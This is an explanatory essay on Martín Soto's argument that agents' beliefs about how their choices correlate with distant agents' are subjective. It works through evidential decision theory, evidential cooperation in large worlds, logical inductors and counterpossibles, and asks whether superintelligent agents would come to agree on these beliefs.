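# Martín Soto's argument that evidential correlations are subjective

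## How a belief about another agent can be a reason to cooperate

AI safety researcher Martín Soto posted the essay "Evidential Correlations are Subjective, and it might be a problem" on 7 March 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Soto argues that facts only partly constrain an agent's beliefs about how its own choice correlates with a distant agent's. Two capable agents could therefore agree on all of mathematics, both want to cooperate, and still fail to do so.

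Soto accepts that everyone's probabilities depend on where they started and that experience usually corrects the bad ones. His worry is limited to one class of beliefs that experience may never correct. He puts only a 20% chance on superintelligences failing to coordinate for this reason, assuming coordination is all they want.

### Choosing the act that would be the best news

Soto starts from evidential decision theory (EDT), which many philosophers reject. Under EDT, one should choose the act that it would be the best news to learn one had chosen, that is, the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what is odd about this rule. Alice and Bob each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without any contact. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

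| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be Alice's probability that Bob cooperates if she does, and q her probability that he cooperates if she defects. The evidential correlation is the gap between p and q, which is how much her choice changes her probability that he cooperates. If she cooperates, she gets 3 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so she expects 3p. If she defects, she gets 5 with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q, so she expects 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Under EDT, she cooperates when 3p > 1 + 4q.

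With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so Alice cooperates. The same condition can be written p − q > (1 + q)/3, so the gap between p and q must be more than a third. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, Alice still takes her own cooperation as decent evidence of Bob's, but she defects because defecting is worth 2.2 and cooperating only 1.8.

A causal decision theorist defects at any values of p and q, because on that view only an act's effects should count, and Alice's choice has no effect on Bob. The probability r that he cooperates is therefore the same whether she cooperates or defects. Defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 4r and cooperating has 3r, so defecting is better by at least 1. The evidential decision theorist agrees that Alice has no influence on Bob, and denies only that influence is all that matters.

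The most persuasive cases for cooperating involve copies, and Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, builds a programme of cooperation on them. Oesterheld starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people each send in a C or a D. A C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and a D adds $5 to the sender's own. If all defect, each gets $5; if all cooperate, each gets $38; and any single player does $5 better by defecting, whatever the rest do. But if the other nineteen are exact copies of the first player, deciding deterministically in identical surroundings, all twenty must give the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then $38 each or $5 each, and the advice to defect looks much worse. Small differences between the copies, such as a lost childhood memory or a letter printed in another font, hardly change this. The correlation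 weakens as the differences grow, but it does not vanish at any particular point.

The standard objection to EDT is that an action can be good news without doing any good. Suppose a gene gives people both a taste for chewing gum and a tendency to fatal throat abscesses, while gum itself offers slight protection. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of abstainers. Chewing is bad news about one's genes, but one should still chew because it lowers the risk of death. Oesterheld replies that this correlation runs through a gene that causes the choice, whereas similar reasoners agree because they reason similarly. He adds that several decision theories take account of the second kind of correlation but ignore the first. This reply doesn't resolve Soto's problem. He notes that his argument applies equally to someone who thinks Alice's output in some logical sense causes Bob's, since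 that person must also form a view of what Bob would do in each case.

### Reading a program without knowing its output

Soto lets Alice and Bob read each other's source code. Neither can work out what the other's code will output, because the two programs are about equally complex, and two programs that simulate each other never finish. Alice therefore looks for clues about what Bob's code will output.

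She might notice that Bob's program seems to defect whenever it throws an exception. She does not know how often that happens, but it makes his defection somewhat more likely. This appears to lower both p and q and give her no reason to cooperate. Or she might notice that the two programs share the same overall logical structure, or that the same training algorithm produced both. This suggests that their outputs will match, which raises p and lowers q, even though it doesn't indicate which act either program will output.

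Alice believes she and Bob are similar, so she assigns high probability to (C,C) and (D,D) and low probability to (C,D) and (D,C), where the first letter is her act. If she assigns 45% to each matching pair and 5% to each mismatch, then p is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 and q is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, as in the worked case. Alice then cooperates, and so does Bob if his beliefs have the same structure. If Alice thinks a match is equally likely whichever act she takes, she cooperates only if she puts that probability above 5/7, about 71%.

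Soto argues that the correlation is a feature of Alice's probabilities, although it can look as though something has passed between her and the other agent. He sums this up with a phrase he credits to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, "it's just your credences". The correlation exists only for someone who does not yet know what the agents will do, and a record of past play need not show it. Oesterheld likewise notes in a footnote that if two similar agents made the same decision over and over, the data would contain no correlation, because neither decision ever varied.

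Alice is herself a program that is still deliberating, so she treats both of her own outputs as possible, even though one of them is mathematically impossible. Soto calls "If my program outputs C, Bob's does too" a logical counterfactual. This is a claim about what would be true if a mathematical or computational statement held, such as one about a program's output, even if that statement may in fact be false. Her p and q are beliefs of this kind, and Soto doubts that any fact determines what they should be.

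### Cooperation with agents nobody will meet

Few agents on Earth are in Alice's position, since people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. The idea applies more often between distant agents. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means promoting the values of distant agents one cannot causally affect, because doing so is evidence that similar agents do the same for one's own values. Oesterheld, who introduced it as "multiverse-wide superrationality", starts from the premise that the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents we can never contact who reason as we do, including some with different values.

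Differences in values make a deal worthwhile. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. This person can add 1 unit to that goal, or 100 units to what distant others value, such as art and science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art and interestingness already has plenty of both, but its world is full of suffering that it could easily reduce. If the two reason alike, each one's generosity is evidence that the other is generous too, and both get more of what they value.

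Real correlations with such agents will be much weaker than 0.9 against 0.1, but Oesterheld replies that there are very many of these agents. If only 0.01% of agents correlate with us, that could still be a billion agents. If our cooperating raises each one's probability of cooperating by just one percentage point, we should expect ten million more cooperators. This result depends on the one-point estimate, which is itself the kind of belief Soto argues is subjective. Oesterheld partly recognized this problem. He wrote that the right way of determining correlations would "probably depend on priors", though he still thought it made sense to speak of a correct solution.

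In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) formalizes these beliefs in a model built on a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts. Treutlein interprets the probabilities as "subjective credences", not as players randomizing their choices. Each player rates an act by its expected utility conditional on taking it, as Alice does with 3p and 1 + 4q.

In one of Treutlein's examples, whether an agent should cooperate depends on how many other agents there are. Two types of agent are equally common, and each agent can cooperate by producing 2 units of value for everyone, or defect by producing 3 units for its own type and nothing for the other. Suppose all agents make the same choice. With one other agent, an agent expects 4 units if it cooperates and 4.5 if it defects. With ten others, it expects 22 if it cooperates and 18 if it defects. Cooperating becomes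 better because the agent gives up its own extra unit only once, while its choice is evidence about what all ten others do.

Treutlein borrows a solution concept called the dependency equilibrium from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a joint belief under which every act with positive probability has an expected payoff, conditional on taking it, at least as high as any other act's. Conditioning on an act of probability zero is undefined, so the definition uses a sequence of beliefs that give every act positive probability and converge to the equilibrium. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma. More generally, Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it makes some players better off than the ordinary non-cooperative equilibrium does and none worse off. Consistency alone therefore allows many different joint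 beliefs.

The model also assumes that all players hold the same belief about what the others will do. Treutlein calls this "too restrictive" unless something, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation, makes the players' beliefs converge. Soto's essay is about agents that may lack any such mechanism.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

All of this depends on ignorance. Oesterheld illustrates the point with a postal worker who has become nearly perfect at predicting replies to Hofstadter's letters, and who tells a player about to post a C that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player now expects the same number of cooperators whatever she sends. Her p and q have become equal, and when they are equal 3p can never exceed 1 + 4q. (Oesterheld goes on to argue that she should have committed herself to cooperating before she heard the news, an idea that leads to updatelessness.)

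Alice's uncertainty is unusual, though, because she has Bob's code. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two reasons someone may be unsure what a known program will output. The person may not know its input, such as the result of an unseen coin toss, in which case only observation helps. Or the person may not have worked out the answer, as with the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π, in which case thinking is enough. The second kind is called logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory does not allow for it. Any true mathematical claim is implied by "1 + 1 = 2", so the axioms require anyone to be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

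Garrabrant and colleagues replace that impossible standard with a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence that day. A slow theorem-prover adds to a list of established results. Traders are betting strategies that a computer can run in polynomial time, and they place orders based on the prices so far.

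Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader that bought one share a day would have a limited sum at risk until the proof arrived, and would then gain 50 cents a day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market, because the value of its holdings is bounded below but not above when judged by every assignment of truth values consistent with the proofs so far. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a market that paid out only on proofs would just be pricing provability, whereas judging trades across all these assignments gives even unprovable sentences sensible prices, with the prices of a sentence and its negation adding up to 1.

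A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists. If a trader's orders change smoothly as prices change, there are prices at which it doesn't trade. So the algorithm merges the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the merged trader doesn't trade.

The guarantees follow from the ban on exploitation. The price of every sentence eventually settles, because if it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. In the limit, theorems cost $1, refuted sentences cost nothing, and the prices together obey the laws of probability. Prices also reflect patterns well before the proofs are found. If a fast program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof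 would take vastly longer to find.

The guarantees barely constrain prices on any particular day. One could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still count as a logical inductor, and there is no useful bound on how long prices take to become good. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical. It is useful as a model of how a reasoner with limited computing power could be reasonable about mathematics, and Soto uses it that way. He pictures capable agents as collections of heuristics, which are learned rules for finding patterns. These rules survive because they predict checkable mathematics well, much as successful traders survive in the market.

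For Alice, the convergence guarantee covers the sentence "Bob's program outputs C". If the program halts, running it long enough proves or refutes that sentence, so every logical inductor ends up with the same price for it. Her q, by contrast, is the price of "Alice defects and Bob cooperates" divided by the price of "Alice defects", and both prices fall to zero if Alice's program in fact cooperates. Conditioning on a sentence that the axioms leave open is safe, because the conditional prices themselves form a logical inductor. If the sentence is mathematically false, Garrabrant and colleagues see intuitive grounds to expect sensible conditional prices before the refutation, but they have not proved this and list it as an open problem.

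## Why Soto thinks no fact settles these beliefs

When a condition is mathematically false, Soto doubts that anything could make one conditional price right and another wrong.

### A coin toss and a digit of π

To work out what would have happened if a quantum coin had landed the other way, or if the laws of physics had been different, one can put the changed condition into the equations and calculate the result. This may take more computing power than anyone has, but a reasoner who knew all of mathematics could give the answer.

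Soto then asks whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were 9. The changed condition is now part of mathematics, which we would need to use to work out the answer. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because the false digit contradicts the rest of mathematics, and from a contradiction one can prove anything, including that the theorem is true and that it is false. One could try to change only the digit, but it follows from the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, so some of those would have to be dropped too. Soto sees nothing that determines how much to keep.

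In practice, people answer based on what they happen to know. Someone who has seen a proof that the theorem fails if the digit is 9 will say the theorem would be false in that case, and someone who hasn't may give it a 50% chance. Neither has to be wrong about π or the theorem.

Alice's p has the same problem if her program in fact defects, because "If my program outputs C, Bob's does too" then starts from a mathematical falsehood. If she and a friend disagree about this conditional and her program turns out to defect, they have nothing left to check. If it cooperates, their disagreement is an ordinary mathematical one about what Bob's program outputs. Soto compares such opinions to conditional bets, which return the stake when the condition fails. Someone who bets on what Bob does under each of ten possible behaviours of Alice's program learns from only one bet and gets the other nine stakes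 back.

Agents still have opinions about the other nine cases, and Soto thinks these opinions come from heuristics trained on other problems. Mathematicians have no general procedure for telling whether one conjecture depends on another, so they rely on a feel for patterns acquired from working on theorems someone could prove. An agent that applies the same habits to a counterfactual gets an answer, but Soto regards that answer as a by-product of predicting real mathematics, "the fumes coming out of the machine".

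### Agreeing on everything checkable

Soto also puts the argument more formally. Let X be the facts of logic and mathematics that agents can check. Two agents, A and A′, each build an internal model, L and L′, to predict X efficiently. If both predict X well, their models must contain much the same information about X. But the models may organize that information differently, so the agents can reach different answers to a question outside X.

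An example with invented numbers, not Soto's, shows how little the checkable facts constrain p. Suppose Alice's program in fact defects, and in both models the chance that it cooperates is only 0.1%. The chance that Alice and Bob both cooperate is 0.09% in one model and 0.04% in the other. The models differ by only 0.05 percentage points on that checkable statement, and the gap closes as both figures shrink towards zero. But p is the chance that both cooperate divided by the chance that Alice does, so it is 0.9 in one model and 0.4 in the other, and it can stay at those values however small the figures become.

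Soto separates this from a weaker worry, that the agents might disagree about X itself. For example, Bob might be wrongly confident that Alice's program defects whatever he does. That would be an ordinary lack of information, which Soto expects powerful agents to overcome, because otherwise "reality would hit them in the face". His stronger worry is that the agents agree about X and differ only outside it. Pressure to get mathematics right would then not be enough to make their beliefs converge. They would also need to have arrived at the same heuristics, which Soto regards as a further assumption that may or may not be true.

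Soto calls a class of predictions "subjective" if there is no ground truth to check all of them against, so that they depend on internal features of the agent that selection pressure may not shape strongly. In a footnote, he rejects the broader readings that these opinions are subjective merely because all probabilities are, and that mathematics is relative. He takes mathematics as fixed throughout, and it isn't subjective by his definition.

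### A belief that play never tests

The difference between 0.9 and 0.4 can change what an agent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, with q at 0.1, defecting is worth 1.4 and cooperating is worth 3p. An agent therefore cooperates if p is above about 0.47, so one with p = 0.9 cooperates and one with p = 0.4 defects.

When two agents with p = 0.9 meet, both cooperate, as each expected, and get 3 each. When two agents with p = 0.4 meet, both defect and get 1 each. This too is what each expected, since q = 0.1 means that a defector should expect defection nine times in ten. Because these agents never cooperate, they test q but never p. Neither finds any reason to revise its belief about p, even though that belief leaves it with 2 units less per round than it would get if both cooperated.

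In a mixed pair, by contrast, the agent with p = 0.9 cooperates, gets nothing, and learns that it was too optimistic, at least about this partner. If this keeps happening, it will defect too. So experience can correct too much optimism about cooperation, but too much pessimism persists, because a pessimistic agent defects and never finds out whether cooperating would have worked.

The trap at p = 0.4 can end, however, if the same two agents keep meeting and learn from the results. They see only defection, so q falls. Once q drops below 0.05, defecting is worth less than 1.2, the value of cooperating at p = 0.4, and both agents try cooperating. The trap is permanent if p is below a third, because cooperating is then worth less than 1 and defecting is always worth at least 1. It could also last if p falls along with q, because each agent takes the long run of defections as a sign of what the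 other would do in any case.

### Two commitments that fail

Soto's own examples are about commitments. In one, Alice considers building a commitment into her program because she thinks it would encourage cooperation. To predict how Bob would react to learning of it, she looks through his code. She finds some regularities that accompanied bad reactions in other programs she has studied, so she drops the idea. Meanwhile, Bob notices that Alice might make this commitment, considers what he would do, and concludes that he would reciprocate. He is surprised when she doesn't make it, and they fail to cooperate.

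Each made a prediction about a case that never arose, and neither was shown to be wrong. So nothing corrects the way Alice judges such cases, and she may make the same choice next time.

In the other example, Alice has already committed to cooperate with any agent that performs a certain manoeuvre in its code. She chose a commitment that would be easy to read using her own heuristics, but Bob has learned different ones. When he examines her program, it seems to him that performing the manoeuvre would make her more likely to defect, so he doesn't perform it. Again, nothing shows that either of them is mistaken.

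If Bob learns of Alice's commitment through a message, his reaction is a mathematical fact that someone could check by running his program on that message. But Soto's agents can learn about each other purely by reasoning about code. Testing Bob's reaction to a different Alice then requires writing a different program for her. Many programs contain the commitment, and Bob might respond well to some and badly to others. Soto doesn't discuss the objection that Bob's reaction can be checked, but it seems to lead back to his difficulty about how much to hold fixed. It also suggests that agents who could exchange commitments in some standard form would have less to disagree about.

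### Why nothing corrects the pessimist

Soto says that both stories are easy to formalize with logical inductors. With certain starting weights on the traders, two inductors can go forever without cooperating, even as their beliefs about real mathematics become arbitrarily good. He doesn't give the construction. Presumably it works because a trader who bets that cooperation would go badly gets its stake back if the bet keeps the agent from cooperating. He claims only that such inductors exist, which fits his estimate of a 20% chance of failure among superintelligences.

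Soto links the problem to a decision theory that alignment researcher Abram Demski set out in *FixDT* (2023), a post to which Soto and others contributed ideas. Demski considers situations where believing something helps to make it true, such as the railway platform in Harry Potter that one can reach only by believing that one can walk through the wall. He represents such a belief as a function that takes the probability an agent adopts and returns the probability that then holds. The agent has to adopt a fixed point, which is a probability the function returns unchanged. If there are several, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

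The agent has trouble learning the function. Suppose the wall opens if the agent is certain it will and stays shut if the agent is certain it won't, so that 1 and 0 are both fixed points. Under a false hypothesis, the wall's chance of opening is half the probability the agent assigns to it. If the agent gives this hypothesis enough weight, 1 stops being a fixed point of its overall belief, and the agent settles on 0. At 0, the false hypothesis and the true function give the same prediction, so nothing the agent sees there can discredit the hypothesis.

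Demski compares this to a weakness in futarchy, a proposal to base decisions on conditional prediction markets. A trader who dislikes an option can bet heavily that it would turn out badly. If the bet moves the price far enough, the option isn't chosen and the trader gets the money back.

Demski thinks agents may be able to learn a fixed point if the world's responses push nearby beliefs towards it. Such fixed points can be terrible, though. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs cause about 5% more runs than it forecast. Its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts to match, and the runs multiply. Demski knows of no result showing that agents would learn to cooperate under either FixDT or EDT.

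Economists have studied beliefs of this kind for longer. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player does the best thing given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs can still be wrong about situations that play never reaches. A shopkeeper might stay out of a town because she expects the shop already there to start a price war. If she is wrong, she never finds out, because she never opens a shop there.

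Fudenberg and Levine (2008) contrast this with a policy maker who adopts a new policy because of a mistaken belief. The policy's results then provide evidence against the belief. Players in a bad self-confirming equilibrium get no such evidence and may never leave it unless they experiment enough with acts they would otherwise avoid. The optimist with p = 0.9 is like the policy maker, and the pair with p = 0.4 are like the shopkeeper.

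The shop in town has some disposition to fight or not to fight, so the shopkeeper's belief is false. Demski likewise assumes there is a true function for the agent to learn, while calling the assumption "metaphysically questionable". In both cases the belief persists only because nothing tests it. Soto's argument is unusual in adding that there may be no fact for Alice to be wrong about. Agents can get stuck even if he is mistaken about this, but if he is right, they also can't settle their disagreement by finding out which of them has the correct p.

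### Learning from similar agents

A defender of EDT could object that Alice doesn't need to know what would happen in an impossible world. The standard formula, as Kocurek sets it out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, contains only the agent's probabilities conditional on each act, and Alice might get these from experience. Suppose she has seen many pairs of programs from one training process, and in 80% of the pairs where the first program cooperated, the second did too. She could then set p at about 0.8 based on ordinary facts.

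Soto already accepts the formula, since he says in a footnote that he takes the counterfactual by conditioning on Alice's output. He questions how anyone could calibrate the resulting number when the condition hardly ever comes true. Past cases clearly help with calibration, but Alice still has to decide which pairs of programs resemble her and Bob. Programs from the same training process might match 80% of the time, and programs with the same loop structure 30%. Both figures are facts, and an agent could give more weight to either without getting any of the data wrong. This answer goes beyond what Soto says, but it fits his view that agents get their sense of similarity from heuristics.

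In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues for using conditional probabilities by describing a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. If the argument works, each agent's two sets of expectations should match, but it doesn't follow that two agents should have the same expectations. An agent with p = 0.9 and one with p = 0.4 can both avoid the Dutch book.

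Kocurek's own argument does more to limit the problem. It concerns functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output. Critics object that this requires supposing a mathematical falsehood. Kocurek replies that this is true only if the agent is certain which algorithm it runs. An agent who is unsure can suppose that its algorithm, whichever it is, outputs cooperation, and that supposition is not impossible. Wolfgang Schwarz had similarly suggested in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that the agent should suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

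People hardly ever know their own decision algorithm, but an AI with access to its source code might. Soto's Alice is the second kind of agent, but he grants that realistic agents would be unsure of their exact algorithms and says that evidential cooperation can survive this. For such agents, p depends partly on the empirical question of what kinds of agent exist and how they behave, which seems to leave less for Soto's argument to apply to. His argument still applies to some extent, because nobody can observe the agents that matter for ECL, and estimating their behaviour means reasoning about algorithms that nobody has run.

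### Whether impossible suppositions have true answers

Some philosophers would dispute Soto's starting point. Philosophers disagree about whether counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, can be false. On the standard account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all the closest possible worlds where its antecedent does. An impossible antecedent holds in no possible world, so every counterpossible is trivially true. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles* that this clashes with intuition. For example, "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger" sounds false.

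The standard account would not help Alice, because it would make both "if her program outputs C, Bob cooperates" and "if her program outputs C, Bob defects" true. Soto's opponents therefore need the rival view, on which some counterpossibles are true and others false.

The best case for it comes from the theory of computation. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) starts from Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of predicate logic, whether it is valid. If there were such an algorithm, we could also determine whether any given computer program will eventually halt, which no algorithm can do either. But we still couldn't determine which statements of arithmetic are true. So one counterpossible about the imagined algorithm is true and another is false.

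Mathematicians establish this with oracle machines, which are ordinary computers attached to a device that correctly answers every question about one chosen problem. If the device answers questions about validity, the machine can solve the halting problem but not the problem of arithmetical truth. These results are theorems, so they don't depend on anyone's heuristics.

*The counterpossibles of science* offers a general reply to arguments of this kind, which is that philosophers' reconstructions of what scientists do are themselves philosophical theories. The paper leaves open whether all counterpossibles are trivially true. Its reply has less force against Jenny than it might, because Jenny can quote textbooks that introduce the subject in these terms, including one with the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?"

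Jenny's example shows that some suppositions contrary to mathematics have objective answers. Soto's claim is only that nothing seems to fix how much mathematics to keep in general. Oracle machines are an exception because their definition specifies exactly what to add to the computer and changes nothing else. "If Alice's program output C" has no such definition. One could reverse the program's output at the last step, in which case Bob's program is unaffected and p equals q. Or one could change the reasoning that the two programs share, in which case Bob's output probably changes too. Alice should defect on the first interpretation and may well cooperate on the second. This comparison is not in Soto's essay, but it shows that answering him would require a definition that specifies what to change in cases like Alice's.

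Kocurek describes a similar dispute over simple arithmetic. Suppose a student answers 11 to "5 + 7 = ?". It seems that the answer would still be wrong if 5 + 7 were 13. But the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and so on down until 0 would be 1. A student with 0 right answers would therefore have 1. Opponents reply that one can't assume the usual rules of arithmetic while supposing that they fail. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when supposing that 5 + 7 is 13, and Kocurek finds the wider debate inconclusive.

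Philosophers who think counterpossibles can be false usually add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by closeness to the actual world. Kocurek doubts that one ranking works for every purpose and suggests tailoring rankings to particular applications. Artificial agents might learn which ranking gives them the most utility in typical situations. That would give Alice a principled way to arrive at p. But if she and Bob learned from different situations, they could end up with different rankings, and each would have good evidence that their own ranking works.

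## Whether capable agents would come to agree

Soto's argument allows one agent to hold p = 0.9 and another p = 0.4 forever, but real agents might never disagree that much. If all capable agents end up with nearly the same heuristics, they will give nearly the same answers about cases that never arise, even if no fact makes those answers right. Soto treats whether this will happen as an open question about the strength of selection pressure, and he is mildly optimistic that it will.

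### Why their heuristics might match

Alice never gets to check most of her counterfactuals, but she does get to test the heuristics she uses to reason about them. She doesn't know which of her two possible outputs is the real one, so she applies the same heuristics to both. When one output becomes real, the result is evidence for or against those heuristics, and she uses the corrected ones on her next problem.

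Some rules do so well that any successful reasoner should acquire them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if no fast betting strategy can find a pattern in the late digits of π, a logical inductor will eventually put about 10% on the claim that the nth digit is a 7. If shares in such claims stayed at 7 cents, a trader could buy one, wait until the digit is known, and then buy another. One share in ten would pay $1, so the trader would make an average of 3 cents a share, and its total profit would grow without limit. Two inductors can start with very different weights on their traders and still end up agreeing about this.

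Soto thinks selection also very strongly favors the belief that a near-copy of an agent will act as the agent does. This is presumably because any agent that studies software will see many pairs of almost identical programs run to the end, usually with the same output. An agent without this belief would keep making mistakes about checkable facts.

Soto thinks it unlikely that a few core heuristics predict every part of mathematics best, in which case all sufficiently intelligent agents would find them and agree about every counterfactual. But he takes seriously a weaker claim, that a compact core predicts best up to some level of complexity. If the core is small enough for every powerful agent to have it, and that level is high enough to include how such agents behave, they will agree on everything relevant to their interactions. Soto compares this to research on "heuristic arguments", which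 seeks a finite procedure for estimating mathematical facts well enough to predict what machine-learning models do. He would count a very strong success there as evidence that a shared core exists.

Human mathematicians already reason about impossible cases. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) notes that they are comfortable supposing, for example, that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either that sentence or its negation is probably a contradiction, and concludes that reasonable heuristics for the task exist. Mathematicians sometimes agree on the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues note that if someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, the mathematician would have mentioned elliptic curves that are not modular. But that answer rested on an existing proof that a counterexample to the theorem would produce such a curve. Mathematicians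 also have similar brains and learn from the same textbooks, so their agreement is weak evidence about agents that developed separately.

### Why they might not

Soto guesses that there is no clear core. He expects more complicated heuristics to keep improving predictions a little at a time. In a logical inductor, new traders would then keep succeeding forever, and some would disagree with their predecessors about conditional bets. He also suspects he may be underestimating how much an agent's early abstractions shape its later ones.

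Soto also worries that possible interactions grow exponentially as agents get more complex, while observations may not. As an invented example, suppose ten yes-or-no features determine how a program behaves. They combine in 1,024 ways, so a record of 100,000 programs contains about 98 examples of each combination on average. Thirty features combine in over a billion ways, and a record ten times as long would cover fewer than one combination in a thousand. A heuristic can be good without being tested on every combination, but two heuristics can both do well on the observed combinations and differ on the rest. The problem may be worse when Alice and Bob are predicting each other, because small differences in how they reason could have large effects.

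The rule about near-copies doesn't help much with agents that are only somewhat alike. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that an agent's control over merely similar agents should drop off sharply as the logical correlation decreases, but leaves open how this works. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, suppose an agent thinks the other player is equally likely to match its act whether it cooperates or defects. It will cooperate if it puts that probability above about 71%. Two agents who put it at 99% and 95% both cooperate, so their disagreement does no harm. If they put it at 75% and 65%, one cooperates and the other defects.

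Decision theorists have no agreed method for settling such cases. According to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), nobody had, to its authors' knowledge, produced a formal account of how to assign the conditional probabilities in problems where the environment predicts the agent. The paper defines rationality relative to a given set of hypotheses, so two agents with different sets could presumably disagree and both be rational.

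Selection for coordination might lead agents to agree even if selection for accuracy does not. People coordinate through language even though they can't read each other's code. Soto attributes this partly to their similar brains and the social way they learn to speak, and partly to selection having shaped humans jointly to coordinate. Agents whose ways of thinking about counterfactuals helped them cooperate might likewise be more likely to survive. But this pressure acts mainly on causal interactions, and the habits it favours may not carry over to agents who never meet. Soto allows that some failures of acausal coordination might lose the participants resources, in which case there would be some selection for acausal coordination too.

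Based on these considerations, Soto estimates a 20% chance that superintelligences would fail to coordinate. He assumes that coordination is their only goal, which excludes other obstacles such as commitment races, so the overall chance of failure could be higher. The chance that their beliefs differ could also be higher than 20%, because agents who disagree might still find a way to start cooperating. Soto calls the intuition behind his view "unjustified" and gives no calculation. The case for convergence is convincing for near-copies and for simple regularities like the digits of π. For agents who are alike in some ways and different in others, neither side has much evidence.

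### Predicting, talking and proving

Even if heuristics don't converge by themselves, agents might get around the problem by using each other's. Alice, for example, could evaluate a commitment by Bob's heuristics instead of her own. Soto replies that this may be harder to compute, since Bob's program is as complex as hers. She would also still have to judge how Bob's program would react if hers contained the commitment, and the two of them can disagree about that counterfactual as well. Soto grants that the attempt might still lead them to better outcomes.

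The agents could also talk. In Soto's example, Alice tells Bob, "If you say coconut, I will Cooperate". Bob now knows for certain that her program outputs this sentence in this situation, but he still has to decide what that implies about how she will act if he says "coconut" or "banana". Using her heuristics, Alice may conclude that a program like hers would only produce the sentence if it were going to keep the promise. Bob may conclude the opposite using his. The same doubt applies to more elaborate proposals, such as an offer to look together for a mechanism they both like.

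Bob could settle the matter by saying "coconut" and seeing what happens, so talking should work better when the agents can start with small deals. They have no chance to practise if there is only a single large deal, and agents who can't exchange messages can't use this remedy.

In a third proposal, the Löbian handshake, each agent cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem says that a formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. This lets both agents find the proof and cooperate without endlessly simulating each other.

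Soto objects that an agent which runs on heuristics would first have to decide whether to rewrite part of itself to adopt the handshake. It would have to predict whether the change would lead to good results, which is again a prediction about a counterfactual. Unless it becomes entirely proof-based, it must also predict how its remaining heuristics will interact with the new part. His objection applies only to agents that haven't yet adopted the handshake. He adds that agents might all choose the handshake because each expects the others to choose it.

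Agents can't avoid counterfactuals altogether if they are to cooperate evidentially, because that cooperation depends on Alice's uncertainty about Bob, as the postal worker case showed. The two agents also can't both wait to see what the other decides. At least one has to choose an act or a policy while still unsure how the other will respond.

### Cooperating at random

Soto considers ε-exploration the natural way to free two stuck logical inductors. An agent acts at random with some small probability ε, so it occasionally tries even actions it thinks are bad. If Alice cooperates at random, Soto says, she may find that Bob reciprocates, and the two can then build up to regular cooperation. But he also says that random actions are sometimes harmful, and that if they are rarer, the agents take longer to get unstuck. He adds that exploration can even end a good arrangement if one agent happens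 to defect.

How long the escape takes depends on how many agents have to deviate at once. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction…*, analysed economic models of social conventions in which agents occasionally deviate at random, and found that change comes faster if it can happen in small steps with stable states between them. If ε is 1% and three agents have to deviate in the same round, the wait is about a million rounds, but it falls to a few hundred if each deviation lasts until the next one.

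The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such stable point, because an agent that cooperates alone gets nothing and has no reason to continue. If two habitual defectors each try cooperating in 1% of rounds, independently of each other, they will cooperate together about once in 10,000 rounds. They could lose less by trying cooperation less often over time, say with probability 1/n in round n. Each agent would then explore about 14 times in the first million rounds and would never stop entirely. But after the first round, they would explore together only about 0.64 times in expectation, however long they play.

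Random cooperation may also be the wrong test of p, which is Alice's probability that Bob cooperates if her reasoning leads her to cooperate. When a private coin toss makes her cooperate, Bob's reasoning still leads him to defect. In the example with ε at 1%, Bob would cooperate only 1% of the times she cooperated at random, and she would conclude that p is about 0.01. Exploration would then make her more pessimistic, even though this estimate may be right about cooperating by coin toss and quite wrong about cooperating by deliberation.

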